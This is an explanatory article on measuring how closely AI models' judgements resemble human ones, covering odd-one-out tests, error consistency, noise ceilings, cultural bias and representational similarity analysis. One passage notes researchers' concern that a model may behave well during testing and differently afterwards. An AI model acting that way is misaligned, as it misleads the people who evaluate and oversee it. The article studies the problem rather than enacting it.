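# Testing whether AI models judge the world as humans do

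## What it means for a model's judgement to resemble a human's

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science compare the judgements of artificial intelligence (AI) models with those of people by giving both the same material and comparing their responses. One simple test is the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, a post from the AI company Google DeepMind. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models, which are AI systems that take images as input, pick the cat because they rely more on surface features such as texture and background colour.

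People and models agree on some triplets. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably pick the cake. Given some lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, people disagree with each other, so there is no settled human answer for a model to match. The starfish triplet is informative because people largely agree with each other and the models choose differently. Lampinen and Greff describe the models as getting such cases wrong, but "wrong" here can only mean "unlike the majority". The task doesn't specify what kind of likeness to use, and background colour is one kind, though not the one most people use.

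### Stimuli, judgements and representations

A stimulus is an item that researchers ask people and models to judge, such as an image, a sound, a word or a described choice. A judgement is the response, such as a label, a rating or a pick from three pictures. For a model, the judgement is the output that researchers score, and the term implies nothing about experience or deliberation.

An interpretation is what the judge takes the stimulus to be and which of its features matter for the task. *Vision gap*, an article by visual perception researchers that DT Next reprinted from The Conversation, gives the example of a coffee mug. Someone packing a box cares most about the mug's size, while someone filling a cupboard groups it with the other drinkware, so they interpret the same mug differently. Nobody can observe an interpretation directly, so researchers infer it from patterns across many judgements.

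A representation is the internal pattern of activity by which a model or a brain encodes a stimulus. Current vision models are neural networks, which receive a photograph as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The output of a chosen layer, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, is the network's representation of the photograph.

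Researchers treat that list of numbers as the coordinates of a point, so photographs with similar lists lie close together. This lets them get an odd-one-out choice from a model that cannot answer in words. They calculate how similar the pictures in each pair are, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining picture as the model's pick. If the fox and the starfish scored 0.7, the fox and the cat 0.5, and the starfish and the cat 0.4, the pick would be the cat. If a model produces text, researchers can give it the three pictures and a question, much as they would with a person.

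### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a model "sees like a human" can mean at least five things: that it is as accurate as people, that it gives the same answers, that it makes mistakes on the same items, that it relates items to each other in the same way, or that it reaches its answers by the same process. Each of these can be true while the next is false. In an invented test that illustrates the differences, a person and a model each name the animal in one hundred photographs, each of a fox, a starfish or a cat.

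Suppose that heavy blur makes the photographs hard, and that the person and the model each name 60 of the 100 correctly. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, both will be right on about 36 photographs and both wrong on about 16. A wrong answer can be either of two animals, so they will name the same wrong animal on about half of those 16. They therefore give the same answer on only about 44 photographs, even though they are equally accurate. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of artificially distorted pictures, shows that the best vision models match or beat human observers overall, although people still did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion. Those scores don't show whether the models and the people gave the same answers.

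Suppose the photographs are no longer blurred, and the person and the model each name 95 of 100 correctly but miss five different ones. Behavioural agreement, the share of items on which the model gives the response that people give, is then 90%, even though the two share no mistakes. This is the lowest agreement possible for two judges of this accuracy. When two judges are both accurate, they agree mostly because both are right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore proposed, in *Beyond accuracy*, measuring error consistency, which is agreement about which items two judges get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce.

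A model could pass that test too and still organise the animals differently. Suppose the model and the person make the same five errors, each time calling a fox curled up on an indoor rug a cat. The person goes by the curled posture and the model by the rug. In the rest of the set, most of the foxes and starfish are on sand and most of the cats are indoors, so the model's representations of foxes are closer to those of starfish than to those of cats. This doesn't affect the names the model gives, but when the task is to pick the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish, the person picks the starfish and the model picks the cat.

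The model in this case lacks representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same items as similar or different. Real models show the same sort of gap. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the source of the starfish example, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that one standard vision model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. They also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both text and images, on a new set of odd-one-out questions. The Gemini models did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, so training on language had not closed the gap.

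Finally, a model might arrange the hundred photographs as the person does, with foxes beside cats and starfish far away, but do so by detecting fur. Grouping furry things together would produce the same arrangement of these photographs as knowing which animals are mammals, so the arrangement alone can't show which the model did. A picture of a Sphynx, a hairless breed of cat, could. According to *Vision gap*, which uses this example, people see at once that a Sphynx is a cat, while many vision systems would take it for an elephant.

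Geirhos and colleagues use two standard programs for sorting a list, Quicksort and Mergesort, to show that different steps can always produce the same result. Similar output is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use a similar strategy. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences between people and AI agents. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents built on three AI models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell people from agents on each task, and graded it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On the 13 matched tasks, it averaged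 0.55 when given only the task scores and 0.88 when given records of how the responses unfolded, such as the order of clicks or the tendency to switch options after a loss.

That is a large difference, but it is weaker evidence about thought processes than its size suggests. The agents worked from still screenshots and sent their actions to separate software that did the clicking, so the interface may account for some of what the classifier detected. Three of the four authors also work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people and machines apart.

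A model can satisfy one of the five claims without satisfying those before it. It could, for example, arrange foxes, cats and starfish exactly as people do and then attach the wrong names to them. Measures of human likeness also correlate only weakly in practice. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compares 69 measures of likeness to human behaviour or brain activity across 80 vision models and reports an average correlation of 0.198, where 1 would mean that the measures rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Some pairs were negatively correlated. A claim that one model is "more human-like" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

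### Resemblance, correctness and values

The naming test has correct answers, so a model that scores higher than people must answer some items differently from them. A model that named all 100 blurred photographs correctly would disagree with the person on the 40 that the person got wrong.

Models are now often more accurate than people without sharing the human pattern of errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to name objects from filled-in silhouettes, using pictures for which an earlier study had published ten people's responses. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 matched the people's errors as closely as the ten people matched each other's, and the median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available model that answers questions about images, never reached human accuracy,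 but its errors followed the human pattern more closely than those of the six other open models of its type.

It is less clear whether greater accuracy reduces resemblance. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) finds that, in one family of vision models, the usual ways of raising accuracy, including larger models and longer training, consistently lowered alignment with human perception. But four models in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, combined high accuracy with human-like errors, which suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. The test has only 80 images, and these four results show parity with people on that one task.

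Whether a model's judgement should resemble a human's depends on what the model is for. A model that reads medical scans should not repeat a radiologist's mistakes. But a designer who uses a model in place of human viewers to check whether a chart is readable needs it to make the mistakes those viewers would make.

Sharing human judgements is also different from sharing human values. Two people can both pick the starfish as the odd one out and still disagree about whether farmers may shoot foxes. *Vision gap* makes the same distinction between representational alignment and value alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The two may be connected, since some researchers argue that a system needs human concepts before it can hold human values. But a high score on the odd-one-out task is no evidence about what a model will try to do.

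### Why researchers make the comparison

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) is the main survey of this work. Its more than thirty authors come from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and they complain that these fields keep rediscovering each other's methods under different names.

Cognitive scientists want to know whether different people represent the world in the same way. Sucholutsky and colleagues trace this question to the philosopher John Locke, who wondered whether one could ever find out that two people see colours differently. Psychologists mostly have to infer a person's representations from behaviour. A model that gives human-like judgements offers them a possible explanation of human judgement, and they can inspect the model's internal workings.

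Engineers want to know where a system will fail, but an accuracy score measures only how many errors it makes, not what kind. A model that mistakes a cat for a tiger is easier to work with than one that mistakes it for an elephant. *Vision gap* gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car approaching a vandalised stop sign. A human driver recognises the sign from its shape and its place at the roadside, but a system relying on pixel patterns might classify it as an advertisement.

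Alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, also worry that a model may behave well during testing and differently afterwards. An earlier version of the survey (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that monitoring a model's outputs is not enough to predict whether it will stay aligned with people or only appears aligned in a restricted test. Researchers are therefore interested in whether a model's representations could reveal something that its outputs do not.

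The survey organises the field around three questions. One is how to measure the similarity between two systems' representations. In the starfish example, a researcher has to choose the photographs, the people and the model, and decide what to record from each, such as the people's picks and the activity of one layer of the model. The researcher then puts both records into a comparable form and applies a formula that yields a score. Each of these choices can change the result. For instance, shape and texture go together in most ordinary photographs, so a test that uses them can overstate the similarity between a judge that uses shape and a model that uses texture.

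According to the 2023 version of the survey, similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how a system turns its representations into answers. The two still constrain each other, since what a system learns to output shapes its representations, and its early representations limit what it can easily learn. Closer alignment with people also does not always improve performance. In a study cited by Sucholutsky and colleagues, models with very high or very low alignment were better at learning new categories from a few examples than models in between.

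Researchers can make a model's representations more like a person's without changing the model, by learning a mathematical transformation that moves the representations closer to human similarity judgements. They can also retrain the model itself, as Google DeepMind did with a method called AligNet.

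## Human reference data: who judged, how far they agree, and the best possible score

Every score for human likeness comes from comparing a model's responses with human reference data, the recorded answers of particular people to a particular question. The largest such dataset for the odd-one-out task uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. To gather the answers, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023, *THINGS-data*) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, ten cents for every 20 triplets (sets of three photographs). The workers saw the three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out, typically in just under three seconds. The researchers told them to focus on the object but did not specify what should make an object odd.

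About 14,025 workers made 5.5 million choices. The researchers discarded 15% of the choices because the workers who made them had answered too quickly, clicked in repetitive patterns or given more than three different ages. That left 4.7 million choices from 12,340 workers. The "human" judgments in THINGS results are therefore those of paid online workers who answer within seconds and pass these filters. Workers could complete as many batches as they liked, so those who completed more have more influence on the results. The objects represent the nouns of American English, which the researchers name as a possible source of bias.

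People can give different answers under different instructions, so a model that matches them under one instruction may not match the same people under another. For *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres*, students at the University of Sydney did the odd-one-out task with 36 stimuli. One group of 21 chose the item that looked different, and another group of 21 chose the item that was conceptually different. A photograph of a tree and the written word "tree" would belong together under the second instruction but not the first. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* adds a third kind of judgement, about which objects appear in the same settings.

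Ratings record more than choices do, because they show degree, such as how sarcastic a person finds a sentence. But people use rating scales differently, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Asking people to choose among three pictures avoids that problem. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 undergraduates, whose average age was under 19, rate sentences on a ten-point scale. One of the six categories was Gen Z slang, and older raters would presumably have produced a different human standard for it.

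Response times can supplement either kind of answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues timed the people who answered their odd-one-out questions and treated a slow response as a sign of uncertainty. This measure is rough because distraction can also slow people down.

### The noise ceiling

When people disagree about a question, no model can match all of them. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could reach, given how much people disagree with each other or with their own earlier answers.

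Suppose a large group of people choose the odd one out from a starfish, a cat and a fox, and 70% pick the starfish, 20% the cat and 10% the fox. Two people chosen at random will both pick the starfish 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), the cat 4% of the time and the fox 1% of the time, so they will agree 54% of the time.

Suppose one model always picks the starfish, while another varies as people do, picking the starfish on 70% of attempts, the cat on 20% and the fox on 10%.

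| Judge | Agreement with a random person | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A random person | 54% | 70% |
| A model that varies as people do | 54% | 70% |
| A model that always picks the favourite | 70% | 100% |

On this triplet, no model can agree with a random person more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, a model must never give the answers that 30% of people give. A model whose answers vary as people's do scores 16 points lower, even though it is indistinguishable from a person on this triplet. A score above the level of human agreement can therefore mean that a model differs from people by being more consistent.

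Some models score higher than the human-to-human figure. On broad comparisons between unrelated categories, the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained on human-like judgements scored between 65.7% and 68.6%, while the human-to-human figure was 61.9%. The researchers explain that they scored the models against the majority answer, and that the models were closer to it than individual participants were. On questions where two of the three pictures came from the same category, one ordinary image classifier scored 93.7% before any training on human judgements, compared with a human figure of 89.2%.

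An average also hides how much people vary. In the silhouette test, Athreya and Malladi used the average error consistency between pairs of people, 0.489, as their ceiling, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The most human-like models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against the group. These scores are within the human range, above the average pair but below the most typical person, who scored 0.616 against the other nine.

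### Why ceilings differ by definition

Researchers rarely have a large group of people judging each item, and with a small group the estimated ceiling depends on how they calculate it. A common method is to leave out one person, find the most common answer among the rest, check whether the person left out gave the same answer, and repeat this for everyone. With the 70–20–10 split and a panel of five, this gives about 62% on average if ties are broken at random. This is lower than the true ceiling of 70% because the four remaining people sometimes favour the cat or the fox by chance.

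If researchers instead count each person's own vote towards the majority, the same panel gives about 72%, because each person is partly agreeing with themselves. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) uses the two calculations as lower and upper bounds on the ceiling, with ten people per set of sentences. According to *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which also leaves out one person at a time, the true model should do at least as well as the lower bound. A model that scores above the lower bound may be closer to the real ceiling than that bound is.

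For ratings, the ceiling is usually a correlation. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024) gives a ceiling of 0.28 for one set of odour ratings and 0.7 for another. It correlates each person's ratings with the average of everyone's, including that person's own. Including a person's own ratings inflates the ceiling, especially when there are few raters. If three people gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, each person's ratings would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average of the three. The difference between 0.28 and 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many raters each set had.

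Another method starts from reliability, the correlation to expect between the average ratings of two separate groups of the same size. If two single raters correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *n* raters is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A model that gave the true value of every item would correlate with the human average at the square root of that reliability. This is higher than the reliability itself because only one of the two sets of ratings being compared contains noise.

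*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in language, uses these formulas to estimate that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item shown out of context, and 25 to 29 per item shown in context. The first estimate implies that the ratings of two individual people correlate at only about 0.39. With eight raters, reliability would be about 0.84 and the ceiling about 0.91. Adding raters raises the ceiling even if people's opinions of the items stay the same.

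Brain recordings raise the same issue. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) shows that the ceiling for a single recording depends on the signal and noise in that recording, while the ceiling for an average also depends on how many recordings were averaged. Averaging raises the ceiling because it reduces noise, so a ceiling calculated for averages is too high for judging predictions of single responses.

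### Two ceilings for THINGS

Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 66.67% for the THINGS odd-one-out data, while Athreya and Malladi use 86.3%, almost 20 points higher.

The lower figure, 66.67%, measures agreement between different people. Muttenthaler and colleagues credit it to a 2020 study by Hebart and others, and it may just be "two-thirds" written to two decimal places. In 2022, two of the same researchers had given a different figure from that study. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, put the ceiling at 67.22%, plus or minus 1.04 points, based on 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly selected triplets. *THINGS-data* gives 68.91% for the original ceiling data, and 68.74% and 67.67% for newer sets. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, by Avitan and Golan (2025), calculated 67.8% by comparing each person's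 choice with the majority of 29 others. The differences are small, and all the figures estimate how well other people's choices predict one person's choice.

Hebart and colleagues measured how consistently workers agreed with themselves by showing them the same triplet twice in one session, with 16 to 20 triplets in between. For a set of 1,000 triplets, they report a consistency of 86.34%. They call this an upper bound because the two showings were only about a minute apart and workers may have remembered their first choice.

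The 0.863 measures how consistently individuals repeat their answers, but Athreya and Malladi describe it as the test-retest consistency of the "human modal choice", the most common answer in a group. They argue that a model's agreement with a consensus is meaningless above the rate at which people repeat that consensus. But a large group's favourite is more stable than any one member's answer. If every member of the starfish group changed their answer three times in ten, a second large group would still favour the starfish. So a model could match the majority more than 86.3% of the time and the result would still be meaningful.

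The choice of ceiling changes how good a model looks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate human choices, and it scored 61.7% on THINGS, which is 93% of the lower ceiling but 71% of the higher one. The lower ceiling is the right one here because the test data are single answers from thousands of different workers. Hebart and colleagues fitted a statistical model directly to the human choices, with 66 numbers for each object, and it reached only 64.1%.

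Even allowing for memory, people agree with themselves much more than with each other. This gap between the two ceilings means that some of the disagreement in THINGS reflects lasting differences between individuals. A model that gives one answer for everybody cannot capture those differences, though a separate model for each person might.

### Disagreement as data

In the 70–20–10 example, scoring against the majority treats the 30% who picked the cat or the fox as mistaken. An alternative is to compare the model's whole distribution of responses with the human one. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. By this measure, the model that always picks the starfish is 0.3 away from the human distribution and the model that varies as people do is 0 away, which reverses their ranking under majority scoring.

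Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argued for this approach using images in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They collected about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and called the result CIFAR-10H. Networks trained on the spread of human labels performed better on unfamiliar images, and on images altered to mislead them, than networks trained on a single label per image.

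*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgements for each of 4,645 items. The main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models of the time were almost perfect where people agreed strongly but barely better than guessing where people were divided, a difference that a single accuracy score doesn't show.

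Estimating how people's answers are distributed requires asking many people. If 70% of people would choose a given answer, the share in a sample of 100 will typically be off by about five points, and in a sample of ten by about 14. Nearly every triplet in the main THINGS data has an answer from only one person, so researchers can directly observe how people split only in the small sets they collected to calculate ceilings. Measuring error consistency also takes more trials than most experiments with people provide. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) found that two influential benchmarks often have too little human data to tell models apart.

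The model must also produce a distribution. A language model can answer the same question repeatedly, but a vision model's similarity scores always give the same pick, so Avitan and Golan convert the scores into probabilities. They divide the similarity of each pair by a number called the temperature, raise *e* to the result, and divide by the total for all three pairs. This gives the probability that the model picks the picture left out of that pair. In the earlier example, the similarities were 0.7 for the fox and the starfish, 0.5 for the fox and the cat, and 0.4 for the starfish and the cat. At a temperature of 0.2, the model picks the cat 63% of the time, the starfish 23% and the fox 14%. At 0.1, it picks the cat 84% of the time.

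Avitan and Golan set each model's temperature so that its responses to 1,000 triplets were as predictable overall as people's. This matches only the average, so a model's responses could still vary on triplets where people agree and be consistent on triplets where people disagree.

The same distribution of human answers can also have different causes. A 70–20–10 split could arise because 70% of people always pick the starfish, or because everyone wavers and picks it 70% of the time. Asking each person twice would distinguish these cases, since people would repeat their answer 100% of the time in the first and 54% in the second. A model whose answers vary between attempts could reproduce the group's split in either case, but it would resemble the individuals only in the second. Some of the variation is also carelessness, which a designer may have good reason not to want a model to copy.

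Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared variation within individuals with variation across a population in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*. They used language models to simulate groups of people and tested them on judgements about colours and concepts. No model showed as much diversity as people. Models further trained to be helpful and harmless generally showed less diversity than versions without that training.

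In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how much human labellers would disagree. The models did poorly, and those trained to reason towards answers that a program can verify did worse, although such training usually improves performance on other tasks. One plausible reason is that this training rewards a model for settling on a single correct answer.

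Training on human uncertainty can bring a model's uncertainty closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over the three choices and compared this with how long people took to answer. On the broad comparisons, the original vision models' uncertainty had almost no relation to human response times, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After training on judgements that included estimates of human uncertainty, the correlations were about 0.5. The trained models are uncertain about more of the same questions as people, but response times cannot show whether the models' probabilities match the proportions in which people divide their answers.

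### Which humans?

All of these methods take some group of people as the standard. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (correlation −0.70).

The researchers also used a task similar to the odd-one-out task, in which the judge decides which two of three things belong together. Given a train, a bus and a railway track, for example, a person might pair the train with the bus because both are vehicles, or with the track because trains run on tracks. Earlier research found that pairing by category, as with the train and the bus, is more common in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. GPT's choices were most like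 those of people in WEIRD societies.

In the starfish example, "The cat and the fox are both mammals" is an answer of the first kind, so scoring a model on it may partly measure how well the model matches one cultural habit of sorting. The size of any such effect in THINGS is unknown, because its triplets are random combinations of objects and many contain no obvious pair of either kind.

Later studies have found a similar tilt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the model to answer as a person from a given country brought the three newer models closer to that country's answers in 71% to 81% of cases, but did not help in the rest. Some of the mismatch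 therefore came from the models' default assumptions about the person they were supposed to represent.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of language models with those of people. The human data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The site had gathered 40 million judgements from more than 200 countries and territories. The researchers gave dilemmas of this kind to 19 language models in over 100 languages, varying features such as the age, sex and number of the people at risk. How well a model matched human preferences differed considerably between languages.

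That result shows that a test in English alone cannot establish a model's agreement with people in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular culture, because many languages are spoken in several countries, and visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. These studies also mostly concern values rather than how people sort pictures.

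### Matching the conditions of the test

Even with a suitable group of people, a comparison can be unfair if people and models face different conditions, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a given test. Poor eyesight or a missing answer option can lower performance without affecting competence. Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each.

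Firestone's work with Zhenglong Zhou on misleading images illustrates the second option. Researchers can make patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as, say, a robin. The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture looks like nothing. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given, people picked the machine's label more often than chance, so the original contrast between people and networks had come partly from the answer options.

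Viewing time can have a similar effect in the other direction. The people in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette data saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and named 72% of the test images correctly. The models had no time limit. Geirhos and colleagues, who collected the human data for a study of texture and shape, kept the display brief so that people would have little time for a second look, which makes the task more like a network's single pass through an image. This is a reasonable way to compare first impressions, but it means that the 34 models that were more accurate than people were compared with people who saw each image only briefly.

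Instructions and practice matter for language models too. Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) examines a claim that people handle sentences with clauses nested inside clauses better than language models do. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with some examples, it did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

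Lampinen's comparison shows that when people get practice trials and models get no examples, a difference in their scores is not evidence of a difference in grammatical ability. Examples in a prompt may teach a model the task, so that its score no longer shows what it could do before, but the same is true of people's practice trials.

Researchers agree less about how far to adapt a test to the model. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked people and three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that the models were inaccurate and tended to say yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that researchers should compare the probabilities a model assigns to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. On that measure, the models were accurate and tracked finer differences in human judgements. Leivada and her colleagues objected that this held people and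 models to different standards, because people had to answer the question. The probabilities are better evidence of what a model has learned about grammar, but researchers who want to know what a user will get from it can learn more from its answers.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect a similarity score. Bollepally and colleagues first gave language models the same instructions as their student raters. They then also told the models to stay within the ten-point scale and justify each rating in one sentence. Agreement with the students' original ratings generally rose, although the students had never received the added instructions.

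## Comparing similarity judgements

Researchers collect similarity judgements in three main ways. They can ask people to rate how alike two things are, such as a dog and a cat, for example from 1 to 10. They can show three items and ask for the odd one out. Or they can ask people to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, and then measure the distances.

Arranging pictures on a screen is the quickest method, because a person who arranges 20 pictures produces 190 distances at once. But a flat screen limits what people can express. For example, someone who thinks four objects are all equally different cannot show it, because no four points on a flat surface are all the same distance apart. Researchers partly get around this by having people arrange many overlapping subsets of the pictures.

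Rating every pair of objects in a large set is impractical, and testing every triplet is even more so. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.7 million pairs and 1.06 billion triplets. A small sample of triplets is enough to estimate the rest, and the 4.7 million usable human choices in THINGS cover only about 0.44% of the possible triplets. The third object in a triplet also gives people a context for comparing the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people will keep them together across many different third objects.

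Some studies make one of the three items an anchor. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tests language models using data from people who saw an anchor word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. Guessing is right half the time in this version, compared with a third of the time in the odd-one-out task.

### Comparing relations instead of parts

A person's judgements and a model's internal activity have no parts that obviously match. One layer of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often use, produces 4,096 numbers for each photograph, and nothing in a person's answers corresponds to, for example, the 200th number. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes the same problem with brain recordings, where a researcher comparing a model directly with a brain would first have to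 work out which unit of the model corresponds to which recording channel.

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had suggested a way around this in 1970. They argued that the relations between representations should match the relations between the objects they stand for, even if no representation resembles its object. A representation of a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a star, because squares are more like rectangles than stars. Shepard and Chipman called this match a second-order isomorphism. Researchers can also use it to compare two systems with no parts in common, as long as both have responded to the same items.

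### From representations to an odd-one-out choice

When researchers derive a model's odd-one-out choice by finding the most similar pair of representations, the result can depend on how they calculate similarity. Mahner and colleagues use the dot product, which multiplies the numbers at the same position in two lists and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each picture: (3, 1) for a dog, (2, 1) for a cat and (3, 6) for a bus. The dot product for the dog and the cat is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. It is 15 for the dog and the bus, and 12 for the cat and the bus. The dog and the bus are therefore the most similar pair, so the model picks the cat as the odd one out.

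The bus scores highly with both animals mainly because its numbers are large. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing each dot product by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarities are then 0.99 for the dog and the cat, 0.71 for the dog and the bus, and 0.80 for the cat and the bus. This makes the bus the odd one out, which differs from the answer the dot product gave for the same representations.

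### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the similarities themselves, without turning them into choices. Suppose the items are a dog, a cat, a car and a bus. The researcher first records how each system responds to each item. For a model, this is usually the output of one layer. For people, it can be ratings or triplet choices. An introduction to RSA from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, also lists reaction times and how often people confuse two items.

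The researcher then calculates a dissimilarity for every pair. A common formula is one minus the correlation between the two lists of numbers, which gives 0 for identical patterns and 1 for unrelated ones. These values go into a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for each item. The two halves of the table mirror each other, so *N* items give *N*(*N* − 1)/2 separate values, or six values for four items.

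The last step is to correlate the two systems' lists of dissimilarities. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values, because there is no reason to expect a model's distances to be on the same scale as a person's. In this invented example, rank 1 is the most similar pair:

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
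| Car–bus | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog–car | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Dog–bus | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat–car | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat–bus | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With *n* pairs and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is this sum. Here that is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

The score is high even though the model ranks all four mixed pairs differently from the person. Most of the score comes from the animal pair and the vehicle pair, which the person and the model both rank as closest. If the model kept those two pairs in place and ordered the mixed pairs at random, it would still score 0.71 on average. If it reversed the human order of the mixed pairs, it would score 0.43. A model can therefore do well in RSA mainly by separating broad categories.

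Real comparisons involve many more pairs, and researchers must choose which of a model's many layers to use. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compared networks with people on 1,484 THINGS objects, which form about 1.1 million pairs. It used the other 370 objects to select the best layer of each network. Selecting it on the test objects would have favoured layers that did well on those objects by chance.

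A model's answers and its internal representations may give different estimates of how similar things are. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles images and text. Similarities based on the model's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with those based on human judgements, compared with 0.42 for similarities based on its internal image features.

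Linhardt and colleagues found the opposite in small language models. The representations of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion adjustable weights, matched the human majority on 80% of word triplets, but its answers matched on only 44%. For the 7-billion-weight version, both figures were 79%. Linhardt and colleagues report the best-scoring layer of each model, while Du and colleagues took Qwen2-VL's features from the end of its image-processing part, before the language part had used them. A low score for one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole model lacks the human arrangement.

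### Recovering dimensions from choices

Mahner and colleagues used RSA to compare people with VGG-16 on the THINGS objects and found a correlation of 0.55. This indicates moderate agreement but doesn't show what people and the network agree about. To find out, researchers infer from the choices a set of properties, or dimensions, that could have produced them.

The method starts by giving each object a random number on each of perhaps 150 unnamed dimensions. It treats the dot product of two objects' numbers as their similarity and turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities, using the exponential formula described earlier for Avitan and Golan's study. It then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices more probable.

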